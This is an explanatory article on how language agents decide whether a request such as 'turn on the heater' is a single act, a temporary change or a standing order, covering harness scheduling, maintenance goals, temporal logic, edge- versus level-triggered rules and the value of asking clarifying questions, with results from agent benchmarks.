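# How language agents turn instructions into triggers, and when they should stop acting

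## What an instruction leaves out

A language agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as device commands, web requests or a scheduler, and sees the results. People instruct these agents in ordinary speech, which is vague about time. Someone may want a single act, a change that lasts for a while, or a condition kept true until further notice, and may use the same words for all three. The agent has to work out which is meant, choose what will trigger the action, and decide what will end it. Parts of this problem came up in home automation, industrial control and agent programming before language models took instructions, and since 2025 researchers have built benchmarks that test language agents on it directly.

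Suppose a user types "turn on the heater" to an agent that controls the heating in a flat. The user may want the heater switched on now, with nothing further to do. They may want it on for an hour because they are about to have a bath. They may want the room kept at 20 °C, which means switching the heater on and off many times rather than leaving it running. If they have been complaining about being cold at breakfast, they may want it on every morning. In a cold room, the first three readings start with the same command to the same switch, so an agent that has picked the wrong one looks right at first, and the mistake only becomes apparent an hour later or overnight.

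### What is running after the reply

Joshi (2026) explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that a language model on its own only writes text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends it a request, reads the reply, runs any tools the model has requested, sends back the results, and repeats this until the work is done. A tool call is the model's request to run a tool. A turn runs from the message that starts the work to the point where the harness hands back control.

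In the heater example, the harness might pass the instruction to the model along with a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call that sets the heater to "on". The harness sends the command to the device and reports back that it worked. The model then writes "The heater is on" and makes no more tool calls, so the turn ends and the model stops running. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the bare model as a stateless text-completion engine, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls and has only the text the harness gives it. If the room drops to 15 °C at three in the morning, the model will not respond unless something calls it again.

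*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment that replays weeks of real news, market data and social media to an agent. It defines an agent as a harness plus a model that acts at separate moments t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, while the state of the world, E(t), keeps changing between them. The model does nothing between those moments, so every lasting instruction needs a timer, a stored rule or a repeated check, either in the harness or in a device that the harness has set up. Heating for an hour needs a timer, while holding 20 °C needs repeated temperature checks. A thermostat can do these checks without the model, whereas an agent that called the model for one every five minutes would make 288 calls a day.

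Jin and colleagues gave their agents three ways to resume work later. A sleep tool resumes the loop after a duration the model chooses. A watcher is a small program the model writes, which checks the world by itself and returns control when it exits. Scheduled jobs are one-time or recurring wake-ups that the agent creates, edits and deletes. All three can wake the agent at any moment, but they led to different results in the experiments. On two tasks that required a web browser, agents with the sleep tool sometimes let entire days pass without meaningful work, and could do catastrophically worse than agents with scheduled jobs. On a forecasting task, agents with scheduled jobs did worse than those with the sleep tool. They woke most often and kept pushing their predictions toward the extremes. No mechanism was best on every task, but for a routine duty like morning heating, it seems safer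 if the repetition does not depend on the model deciding each time to come back.

*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes a production system in which coding agents that ran their own loop would silently stop. The operators moved the scheduling into the operating system, and those failures went away.

A stored rule can also lapse without the person knowing. Anthropic's documentation for scheduled tasks in Claude Code, a coding agent, explains that a one-time reminder deletes itself after running and that a recurring task expires seven days after its creation, which limits how long a forgotten loop can run. Tasks also fire only while the program is open and idle. An agent that used this scheduler for "every morning" would heat about a week of breakfasts and then stop, and it would miss any morning on which the laptop was shut. (For work that has to last, Anthropic points users to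 other schedulers.)

### What sets the action off

An event happens at an instant, such as when the clock reaches seven, a door opens, or the temperature falls below 20 °C. A state holds for a period of time, such as while it is night, the door is open, or the room is below 20 °C. Either can be the trigger, which sets off an action. A rule may fire once at the change (edge-triggered) or at every check while the state lasts (level-triggered). A guard condition is a state that must hold when the trigger occurs for the action to run. In "at seven, turn on the heater if someone is home", seven o'clock is the trigger and someone being home is the guard.

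That "if" leaves open when the condition must be true. According to the Home Assistant documentation page *Automation conditions*, the home-automation software checks a condition once, when the automation runs. The condition does not start anything by becoming true, and the software does not check it again. So if the last person leaves at five past seven, the heater stays on in an empty flat. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, report that researchers disagree on the same point for actions that take time. Some hold that a precondition need only be true at the start, others that it must stay true throughout. Shams and colleagues choose "throughout" for their own system. A person who says "if someone is home" has probably not considered the question, and would probably also choose "throughout" if they thought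 about the cost of heating an empty flat.

### Goals that end and goals that stay

Agent theorists had named most of the possible interpretations of the heater instruction well before language models. An achievement goal is a state to reach, and the agent drops the goal once it reaches that state. A maintenance goal is a condition to preserve, and the agent keeps the goal after first meeting the condition. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) gives a self-driving car's destination as an example of an achievement goal and a thermostat's temperature range as one of a maintenance goal.

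In 2010 Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, gave more exact definitions, for programs that keep explicit beliefs, goals and plans (BDI stands for belief, desire, intention). They separate three kinds:

- **perform(τ, S, F)**: carry out a task τ. The goal succeeds when one of the agent's plans for the task runs to completion.
- **achieve(S, F)**: reach a state S. The agent checks S while a plan runs and after it finishes, and if S is still false it plans again, even if the plan itself went through without error.
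- **maintain(C, π, R, P, S, F)**: keep a condition C true. R is a goal of recovering C after it fails, π is a way of predicting that C will fail, and P is a goal of preventing that.

In all three, S is the condition for success and F the condition for failure. The difference between performing and achieving matters even for the simplest reading of the heater command. If the relay is broken, an agent that performs "switch on" sends the command, gets no error, and is finished, while an agent that achieves "the heater is on" finds the heater cold and tries something else.

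A maintenance goal, by contrast, ends when S or F becomes true, not when C is true. If nobody has specified an S or F that can happen, the goal never ends. Thangarajah and colleagues mention in passing that such goals may never be dropped.

Reactive maintenance (R) waits for a violation and then repairs it, as when a heater comes on after the room falls below 20 °C. Proactive maintenance (P) acts on a forecast, as when the heater comes on while the sun is going down because the room is expected to be below 20 °C in half an hour. This keeps the room more comfortable when the forecast is good but wastes fuel when it is not. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, noted that almost all agent platforms of the time handled only reactive maintenance.

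Yadav and Sardina also give an automated method for checking what such agents can bring about. The time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of goals and agents for achievement goals, but only polynomially for reactive maintenance goals. This is probably because the method must keep track of whether an agent has already reached an achievement goal, while a reactive maintenance goal is active exactly when its condition is false, so the present state of the world is enough. The same applies to a language model that starts with an empty memory. It can tell from the thermometer whether the room needs heat, but if someone asked for the heater to be turned on once and it is now off, the model can't tell whether the request is still waiting or whether the agent turned the heater on at noon and somebody has since turned it off.

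In English, "turn on" can express either a direct command or a set-point for a feedback loop, but some home-automation languages make the user choose between the two. *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources* (2024) describes one in which the things a rule can control have names like LightSET, which takes a direct command, and TemperatureKEEP, which takes a set-point.

It is easier to tell when to remove a repairing rule if the rule belongs to a goal. Bordini and Hübner (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, observe that programmers typically write reactive rules that belong to no particular goal, and propose placing them inside the plans for a goal. If the rule "if cold, then heat" belongs to the goal of a warm room, it can be removed along with that goal, whereas a free-standing rule has no obvious point at which to remove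 it.

### Eventually, always, until

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, can express these differences precisely. It treats time as a sequence of moments and adds a few operators to ordinary logic. Three of these operators are enough to express most household instructions.

| Operator | Symbol | When it is true | Household sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
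| eventually | ◇p | p holds now or at some later moment | The room gets warm at some point. |
| always | □p | p holds now and at every later moment | The room is never below 20 °C. |
| until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that | The heater stays on until the room reaches 20 °C. |

An achievement goal requires a condition to hold "eventually". A maintenance goal seems to require it to hold "always", but a reactive agent can't guarantee that, because it acts only after the room has got cold. It can aim for □(cold → ◇warm), which means that whenever the room is cold, it is warm again at some later moment. Theorists often use fewer operators. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the logic to define a class of goals that is meant to include following instructions, with only "eventually", "next" and "now". Those were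 enough for the paper's proof, but the class does not include "keep the room at 20 °C".

"Until" causes the most trouble. The standard operator, p U q, is strong, meaning it is true only if q eventually occurs. The weak version, p W q, defined as (p U q) ∨ □p, is also true if q never occurs and p continues forever. Suppose a small heater is set in January to run until a large room reaches 20 °C, but it can't warm the room that much and runs all winter. The instruction has been followed under the weak reading and has failed under the strong one, although at no moment could anyone have said that it had failed.

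Software that checks such formulas while a system runs has to deal with this. *Bringing Runtime Verification Home* (2018) describes monitors for an apartment that return one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated, or not yet determined. If the heater is on and the room is still cold, the verdict for "on until warm" is "not yet determined" after an hour and also after ten days, because the room might still warm up. An instruction with a deadline, such as "until the room reaches 20 °C, or for two hours at most", can fail at a definite time, and a harness can enforce the deadline with a timer.

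One of the apartment's rules is that when someone turns on a light switch, the light must come on at the next moment and stay on until the switch is off again. In symbols, this is □(s → ○(ℓ U ¬s)), where ○ means "at the next moment". If U is read as the strong "until", the formula also requires someone to turn the switch off eventually, which the English sentence does not.

Neither version of "until" specifies what happens afterwards. A heater that stays on after the room has reached 20 °C satisfies "on until warm", though nobody who gives that instruction means that. To get the heater to turn off at the right moment, one has to write (on ∧ cold) U (off ∧ warm).

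In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students and researchers in four rounds over two years and found that they made more errors translating English into linear temporal logic than reading formulas or checking them against examples. In the tests reported in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models generally succeeded more often on requirements with a clear condition and response, or a clear "until". Every model perfectly translated one requirement that the benchmark rated as hard, about retrying a failed setup until one of several stopping conditions occurs. These were technical requirements, so the results only hint at how models would handle kitchen instructions, but translation may not be the main obstacle with "turn on the heater", because the sentence has no condition or "until" to translate.

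### Seven fields

Shams and colleagues write each obligation or prohibition as a record of the action that activates it, the action it targets, a deadline, and a penalty for violation. One example is a duty to stop distributing water for two time units once poison is found in it. This record has a trigger, an action and an end, but no field for what happens to the water supply afterwards or who may lift the order. An instruction to an agent needs both of these, and a complete instruction fills seven fields. Here are the fields for two readings of the heater command, given at six in the evening.

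| Field | Run it for an hour | Keep the room at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The request itself | The reading falls below 19.5 °C |
| Guard condition | None | Someone is home |
| Action | Switch the heater on | Switch the heater on, then off at 20.5 °C |
| Repetition | Once | Every time the trigger occurs |
| End condition | Seven o'clock | 30 April |
| Restoration | Put the heater back as it was at six | Go back to the earlier heating schedule |
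| Who may cancel | The speaker | Any adult in the household |

An instruction to run the heater for an hour states the action and when it ends, and an agent can infer with little doubt when to start and whether to repeat it. The state to restore afterwards is easy to get wrong. If the heater was already on when the hour began at six, an agent that switches it off at seven leaves the room colder than it would have been without the instruction.

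In the other column, the person has supplied only one number. The half-degree margins keep the heater from switching on and off repeatedly around 20 °C, and any engineer would add them without asking. The guard, the April date and the list of people who may cancel are guesses, and a wrong one could annoy somebody. Leaving the end condition empty is also a guess, because the rule then behaves like a latch, a control element that stays on until someone resets it.

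A person's right to give or cancel an instruction can also change while the rule is running. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, points out that a scheduled action someone authorised last week may no longer be permitted today. A lodger who set the heating in November and moved out in January should no longer control it, but the rule will keep heating the room until April unless somebody finds and cancels it.

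## Deciding whether a request is a single act, a temporary change or a standing order

Few people would specify every detail of a request, but most give some clue about whether they want a single act, a temporary change or a standing order, which stays in force until it expires or someone withdraws it. An agent can check these clues in order, starting with the ones that are hardest to misread, and choose a default or ask a question only if the clues don't settle the matter.

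### Reading the clues

The agent should first check for explicit time phrases, such as "for an hour", "until six", "every morning" and "from now on", because they largely determine the type of request and override every other clue. "Open the window for ten minutes" requests a temporary change, even though "open" alone suggests a single act. The agent still has to check what the time applies to. "Turn the heating down at ten" gives a start but no end, and "turn the heating down tonight" could mean for tonight only or from tonight on.

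If a request has no time words, the agent can look for a situation that will end, as in "while I read" or "for this call". Such a phrase makes the change temporary, so the agent may know that it has to undo the change before it knows when. The word "for" doesn't always introduce a situation that will end. The film in "turn on captions for the film" will be over in two hours, but "turn on captions for my grandmother" names a person, who may be visiting for the weekend or may live in the house.

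The verb is a limited clue to which kind of request the user is making. "Open", "send" and "delete" describe a change that happens once, while "keep", "hold" and "make sure" describe a condition to preserve. This is roughly the distinction between achievement and maintenance goals. But someone who says "keep the door open" while carrying in the shopping wants it shut afterwards, and "open the door" doesn't specify how long it should stay open. A few verbs do rule out a reading. For example, "send an email" can't mean a temporary change. But "turn on" and "enable", which people use for most device settings, can mean any of the three.

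The agent then has to look beyond the wording of the request, at the user's calendar and the device. If someone asks at two o'clock for less motion on their screen, and their calendar shows a video-editing session until four, they probably want the change only for that session. The device's current setting shows what the user chose before, and the agent has to read it anyway if it is going to restore it later.

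Past requests also help an agent interpret a new one. In *PersonalAlign* (2026), annotators sort phone requests by how often they recur. A "moment" intent is rare or new and needs a full description. A "preference" intent has come up often enough for the agent to fill in the details, and a "routine" intent is so regular that the agent can infer it from the time and setting alone. If someone has switched Do Not Disturb on at eleven and off at seven most nights, they probably want the same tonight.

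An agent can infer less from a user's habits on an unusual day. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, divides details into those an agent can recover from a user's history and "ask-only" ones, such as the context of the current occasion. Whether a change is temporary often depends on the occasion, so an agent may not be able to tell even from years of history.

| Request | What decides it | Reading |
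|---|---|---|
| "Open the window for ten minutes." | Time words | Temporary change |
| "Silence my phone while I read." | A situation that will end | Temporary change |
| "Send Maya the address." | The verb | Single act |
| "Keep the hall light on." | The verb | Standing instruction, unless something points to an end |
| "Reduce motion on my phone", with an editing session in the calendar | The calendar | Probably a temporary change |
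| "Enable Reduce Motion", with an empty calendar | Nothing | A default or a question |

### The Implicit Intelligence study

Language agents often miss these clues. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) examined whether agents meet requirements that users expect but never state. They built 205 scenarios around 303 actions from Apple's Shortcuts app and tested 16 models on them in a simulated world.

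A text file describes each world's three to five apps or settings, their current state, the available actions, and hidden rules about side effects. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone by following the file. The agent receives the user's request and a list of actions, and must use an action to check any setting. It takes one step at a time until it declares the task complete or reaches 50 steps. Another model, GPT-5.2, then checks the agent's actions and the phone's final state against a list of pass-or-fail criteria.

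In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that they can each listen to a podcast through one earbud. The phone's sound balance is set towards the right, at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent has to connect the AirPods, switch to mono so that each earbud carries the whole sound, centre the balance, and restart the podcast, which the switch to mono has paused. GPT-5 did all of this and met all four criteria, but it left the phone in mono with the balance centred. Sharing a podcast is clearly temporary, and the user may have set the balance to 0.85 because they hear badly in one ear, but no criterion required the agent to restore the old settings.

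The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios. GPT-5 did so in 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5%, and the weakest model, Gemma 3n E4B, in 4.9%. GPT-5.2-pro met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario, so it must have met a little under half of them in the scenarios it failed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave six models more time to reason, which made little difference. The changes ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 3.4.

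Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which a model met some criteria but missed others, concentrating on cases where the agent could have discovered what it needed. Among other patterns, they found that agents changed settings without checking whether the change should last. Ten models did this, and agents made no plan to revert the change for 64% of requests with a temporal scope. In the typical case, a user asked the agent to reduce motion for video editing, and the calendar showed that the editing session ended in two hours. The agents turned on Reduce Motion, an accessibility setting that cuts down animation across the whole phone, and scheduled nothing to turn it off.

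In a related failure, agents lost track of the user's original settings. Across seven models, they failed to restore them in 58% of scenarios with temporary changes. In one scenario, a user is playing ocean sounds they chose and asks for fewer distractions while reading. The agents switch the sounds off and never switch them back on.

Sometimes a narrower tool would have avoided the problem. A user who can't read the small print on a PDF map needs the Magnifier, which leaves nothing to undo once closed, but agents enlarged the text or inverted the colours across the whole phone. Four models made this kind of mistake, in 43% of the scenarios where it was possible. Successful agents tended to check the calendar, the sound settings or the playback device before changing anything, which is some evidence that agents should look at the current situation before choosing a default.

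These percentages don't measure how often agents forget to undo things in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter took the 64% and 58% from partial successes they selected as informative, and they give no counts with the percentages. They also filtered the scenarios for difficulty. During drafting, a model made each scenario harder until an agent failed it or the attempts ran out, and they kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Each run ends when the agent says it is finished, so the study can test whether an agent planned to turn Reduce Motion off, but not whether it would have done so two hours later. The models are also at least a generation old, and current ones may well do better.

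The agents also could not ask the user anything. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter defend this restriction by arguing that many assistants run in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome, but an agent with a sensible question had to guess.

They also warn against reverting changes that the user meant to keep. If a user says "enable Reduce Motion" and nothing suggests it is for a particular occasion, the change should be permanent. An agent that reverted everything would score perfectly on the measure behind the 64% figure, but it would frustrate someone who turned the setting on because animations make them dizzy and found it off again every evening.

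### Carrying the reading forward

Even an agent that reads the request correctly will fail if the reading disappears at the end of the turn. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and classified how each system treats what the user wants. One of their six categories, temporal scope, has three values:

- **Momentary**: the system applies the intent in the current turn and keeps nothing that could reliably influence later ones.
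- **Decaying**: the intent stays available but loses influence as new content builds up, as when an early instruction sinks in a long conversation.
- **Persistent**: the system carries the intent forward at full strength until someone revises or revokes it.

These values resemble the single act, the temporary change and the standing order, but they describe how a system treats an instruction, not what the user meant. Momentary treatment is fine for a single act. A temporary change needs persistent treatment, because the agent must keep the end time and the old setting intact until it uses them. The agents that left Reduce Motion on had treated a temporary request as momentary. Decay can't replace an end condition, because the instruction fades at a time nobody chose and the phone's setting stays changed.

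Ram and colleagues studied systems for creative work such as writing, coding and design, and excluded those for configuration and operational control. Their categories are still useful for describing a phone or heating agent, but their review doesn't show how common each treatment is among such agents.

### Leave it, undo it or ask

Suppose the clues have run out, and the agent has only a rough probability p that the user wanted Reduce Motion for this session alone. Leaving it on wrongly costs 10, because the user may put up with an odd-looking phone for weeks before finding out why. Undoing it wrongly costs 2, because the user notices and turns it back on. Asking costs 1, whatever the answer. (The units are arbitrary, and only their ratios matter.)

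Leaving the setting on is a mistake only if the user meant it to be temporary, which has probability p, so its expected loss is 10p. The expected loss from undoing it is 2(1 − p), since that is a mistake only if they meant the setting to last.

| Chance that it is temporary | Leave it on | Undo it | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | Leave it on |
| 30% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1 | Ask |
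| 80% | 8.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Undo it afterwards |

With these losses, the agent should leave the setting on if the probability is below 10%, ask if it is between 10% and 50%, and undo the change if it is above 50%. But the losses depend on the person. If animations make someone ill, wrongly undoing the change might have a loss of 10 and wrongly leaving it on a loss of only 2. At 30%, the agent should then leave the setting on without asking, for an expected loss of 0.6.

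Decision theorists call what a question is worth its value of information. A truthful answer removes the risk of either mistake, so in the original example the question is worth whatever the agent would otherwise expect to lose, which is the smaller of 10p and 2(1 − p). This value peaks at about 1.67, when p is one in six. *Proactive Service Agents*, a 2026 paper on when assistants should step in, shows formally that asking can't have positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of what it could do next. For example, if a sensor turns the hall light off after five minutes in any case, there is no point in asking how long it should stay on.

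In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into language agents. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, simulates answers to several possible questions, and estimates how much better it could act after each answer. It then subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's estimated gain. If any result is positive, the model asks the question with the largest one; otherwise it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses much the same test.

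A simpler method is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. In the Reduce Motion example, an agent that is 60% sure the change is temporary should undo it without asking, since the expected loss is 0.8. An agent that is 88% sure the change is permanent should ask, since leaving it on has an expected loss of 1.2. No single confidence threshold gets both right. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best of the hand-tuned thresholds and other simple rules in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It still depends on the model's probabilities. If the model estimates a 5% chance that the change is temporary when the true chance is 30%, the agent will leave the setting on without asking.

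People also seem to weigh doubt and stakes, although not in these proportions. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) gave 120 participants scenarios in which someone tells them to do something, such as fetching a pot from a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to act, ask or do nothing. Any doubt raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, and more doubt raised it no further. The rating rose by only about 4 points when a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer rather than opening the wrong cabinet.

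Some of the scenarios left it unclear when to act, rather than when to stop. The pattern in those scenarios was similar but too uncertain to rely on. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary how burdensome asking was, so the experiment can't show how much annoyance people would accept to avoid an error.

### Too many questions

An assistant that asks about every setting is of little use, since the user could often change the setting in the time it takes to answer. Anthropic seems to agree. Its April 2026 instructions to Claude, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, call for "a reasonable attempt now" when a request leaves out minor details. Claude should ask first only if it can't answer the request at all without the missing information, and should try tools such as the calendar before asking. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page,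 these instructions cover the Claude apps but not the API, through which developers build their own agents.

OpenAI puts more weight on consequences. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) adds that the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

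The Reduce Motion numbers mostly support the objection, since a good default matters more here than a willingness to ask. An agent that never asks, but always chooses between leaving the change on and undoing it by which has the lower expected penalty, does at most 0.67 points worse than the best policy. An agent that always asks can do 1 point worse when the answer was obvious. Leaving every change on can do much worse than either, with an expected penalty of 3 points if there is a 30% chance that the user wanted the change undone, and 8 points if the chance is 80%. Many agents in the Implicit Intelligence study left every change on.

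The burden of a question also depends on who has to answer it. The user profiles in *PrefIx* (2026) range from people who want an agent to act without confirmation to people who want to confirm every action. If the burden is 2 for one user, the agent should never ask them about Reduce Motion, because no answer is worth more than 1.67. If it is 0.2 for another user, the agent should ask whenever the chance is between 2% and 90%.

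An agent can ask fewer questions if it checks the user's calendar first. Suppose 100 users say "enable Reduce Motion", and 30 of them want the change to be temporary. Of those 30, 20 have a matching session in their calendars, as do 5 of the other 70. Among the 25 users with a session, the chance that the change is temporary is 80%, so the agent can undo it after the session without asking. Among the other 75, the chance is about 13%, and the agent should still ask. Checking the calendar lowers the average penalty from 1 to 0.85 and the number of questions by a quarter.

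It rarely pays to keep searching. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures:

q(k) = ra(1 − a)ᵏ / (1 − r + r(1 − a)ᵏ)

If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the user's records, and an 80% chance that a search finds it when it is there, the first search has a 40% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 13% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 3% chance. After one or two failures, the agent should probably ask the user or use the default.

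The agent can act before it gets an answer, because the user wants Reduce Motion on now under either reading. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the answer may arrive while it works, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. A question about undoing a change can also wait until the session ends, though the harness then needs a timer. The user may not have decided at two o'clock whether they like the setting, and a question in the middle of editing could be more disruptive than one at four. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks.

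When one person oversees several agents, the agents' questions also compete for that person's attention. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that evaluates each task separately can be optimal in general, because the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting. They propose a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

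One answer can also apply to many later requests. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests agents that may ask about a "standing rule", a long-term preference that applies to a decision the user will face again. Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 1, and there is a 5% chance that a user always wants Reduce Motion off after editing. If leaving it on carries an expected penalty of 0.5 per session, asking isn't justified for a single session. Over ten sessions the expected penalty grows to 5, so it is worth asking once.

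The agent may apply the user's answer too widely. A user who once agreed that Reduce Motion should go off after editing hasn't said whether the captions they turned on for their grandmother should go off too. *Always-On Agents* describes how a preference for fast checkout can become, over many harmless-looking turns, permission to skip the confirmation on a purchase. It also points out that benchmarks for stored preferences reward agents for following them, but none rewards agents for correctly declining to apply one.

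## Choosing the trigger

After deciding that a request calls for a rule, an agent has to choose the rule's trigger. A user who says "When it is above 20 °C, notify me" could want one message when the room passes 20 °C (an edge-triggered rule) or a message at every check while it stays above that temperature (a level-triggered rule). People who program their own homes have mixed up the two for years, and several research groups have studied which rules and wordings confuse them.

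### Three rules on one set of readings

A level-triggered rule uses only the present reading:

```
every minute:
    if temp > 20: notify
```

An edge-triggered rule also stores whether the last reading was above 20 °C, and fires only when the answer changes from no to yes:

```
was_above = (temp > 20)        # at creation
every minute:
    is_above = (temp > 20)
    if is_above and not was_above: notify
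    was_above = is_above
```

A third version fires at the same edge but then has to be re-armed. After one message, it sends no more until the room has cooled below a second, lower threshold:

```
armed = (temp <= 20)           # at creation
every minute:
    if armed and temp > 20:
        notify
        armed = false
    if temp < 19.5: armed = true
```

Here is what each rule does in a room that hovers around 20 °C for seven minutes.

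| Minute | Reading (°C) | Level | Edge | Edge, re-arming below 19.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | | | |
| 2 | 20.1 | notify | notify | notify |
| 3 | 20.3 | notify | | |
| 4 | 19.9 | | | |
| 5 | 20.2 | notify | notify | |
| 6 | 20.4 | notify | | |
| 7 | 19.8 | | | |
| Messages | | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Someone who wants to know that the room has warmed up probably wants the single message. If the room then stayed above 20 °C for six hours, the level-triggered rule would send 360 more. But re-arming also has a drawback, because the third rule sends nothing if somebody opens a window, the room cools to 19.6 °C and it is warm again an hour later. The right gap depends on how noisy the sensor is and how far the room usually drifts, and the user has mentioned neither.

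The interval between checks also matters. An agent that checked every three minutes would read 19.4, 19.9 and 19.8, and none of the three rules would fire, even though the room was above 20 °C at four of the seven readings.

To choose between edge and level, an agent can consider what happens if the action runs twice and what happens if it never runs. Telling a heater to switch on when it is already on does no harm, but ordering food twice does. *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto et al., 2022) repeats an example from earlier research, in which a rule orders a pizza if the user comes within a mile of a pizza shop. If the software evaluates that rule repeatedly, it keeps ordering pizzas until the user leaves the area.

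However, a level-triggered rule recovers from interruptions. If the harness is down when a room falls below 18 °C, a level-triggered heating rule will turn on the heater at the first check after the harness restarts. An edge-triggered rule may miss the fall unless the harness saved the last reading before it stopped. So level triggering is usually safer for heaters, and edge triggering for messages and purchases.

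### When the condition is already true

Suppose the room is already at 21 °C when the user asks for the notification, and it stays there until evening. The level-triggered rule sends a message within a minute. Neither edge-triggered rule sends anything, because the temperature never crosses the threshold. If the user had made the request just after the third reading in the table, the plain edge rule would have fired once, at minute 5, and the re-arming rule would not have fired at all.

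This silence comes from the first line of the pseudocode. If `was_above` started as false regardless of the temperature, the edge rule would fire at its first check in a warm room. Programmers can reasonably choose either initialization, and the sentence "when it is above 20 °C, notify me" doesn't specify which.

Home Assistant stays silent. Home Assistant's *Automation triggers* page gives the example of a door that is already open when the user saves a rule about its opening. The rule does nothing until the door closes and opens again. In a forum thread called *Automation is not triggered*, a user had written a rule to send a notification and switch on a heater when it got cold. More than two hours later neither had happened, although the outdoor temperature was 3.7 °C, because it had already been below the threshold and so never crossed it. Another user replied that this was a common question.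 (The first user also asked whether turning the heater off again needed a separate rule.)

An agent can easily avoid this by checking the condition when it makes the rule. If the condition already holds, the agent can act at once or tell the user. Acting at once is probably right for a notification. But if the instruction is to buy a ticket when the price falls below £50, and the price is already £45, the user may not know that, so the agent might ask before spending the money.

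Rules with two conditions go wrong in much the same way. Home Assistant's *Understanding automations* page uses the instruction "When Paulus enters home and it is after sunset, turn on the lights". If Paulus gets home at five and the sun sets at six, the lights stay off, because the software checked for sunset only when he arrived. For the lights to be on whenever he is home after dark, the rule needs two triggers, his arrival and the sunset, and must check both conditions whichever trigger fires. *Automatic trigger generation for rule-based smart homes* (Nandi and Ernst, 2016) presents a tool for rules with too few triggers. The tool analyses a rule's actions to work out which triggers it needs.

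### How people read the rules

Huang and Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, argued that earlier research had neglected the differences between event and state triggers and among three types of action. An instantaneous action, such as sending an email, is over at once. An extended action, such as brewing coffee, takes time and then finishes by itself. A sustained action, such as turning on a light, leaves something changed until someone or something changes it back.

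In two user studies, Huang and Cakmak found that people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules for a behaviour they wanted. Combinations that can cause these problems are easy to find.

| Trigger | Send an email | Brew coffee | Turn on the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door opens (event) | One email each time | One pot each time | The light comes on, but for how long? |
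| The door is open (state) | One email, or one after another? | One pot, or pot after pot? | Does the light go off when the door shuts? |

Only two of the six cells are clear, and in both an event triggers an action that ends by itself. People are perhaps least likely to notice the problem in the bottom right cell. "If the door is open, turn on the light" sounds as though the light will turn off when the door closes, but most rule software will leave it on.

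Joining two triggers causes further problems. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019), in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error*, give examples that draw on Huang and Cakmak's work. Someone who wants an email whenever they get to work on time writes "If I arrive at work and it is 9am". Both halves are events, so the email goes out only if the person arrives exactly at nine. They wanted an event, the arrival, to trigger the email only if a state also held, that it was not yet past nine. A rule that joins two states, such as "if the door is open and the light is on", could fire once, when both become true, or continuously while they remain so, and people have no clear idea which the software will do.

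### "If", "when" and "while"

Huang and Cakmak recommended that rule editors use different wording for events and states. They suggested "when" or "if" and active verbs such as "turns" for events, and "while" or "as long as" and forms of "be" for states. Later studies have supported about half of this advice.

Zancanaro and colleagues compared ordinary IF rules with rules in the form WHEN (an event) WHILE (a set of states) THEN (a list of actions). They gave non-programmers eight scenarios, each with a goal and a set of rules that either achieved it or contained a bug, and asked whether the rules would work. Participants understood the rules better in the WHEN and WHILE form. One group also read that the software evaluates its rules repeatedly, while another read only about how to structure a rule. The researchers found some evidence that the fuller explanation helped people spot the faulty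 rules. In a second study, participants talked through the same kind of task, and their comments suggested that the words WHEN and WHILE helped them tell events from states.

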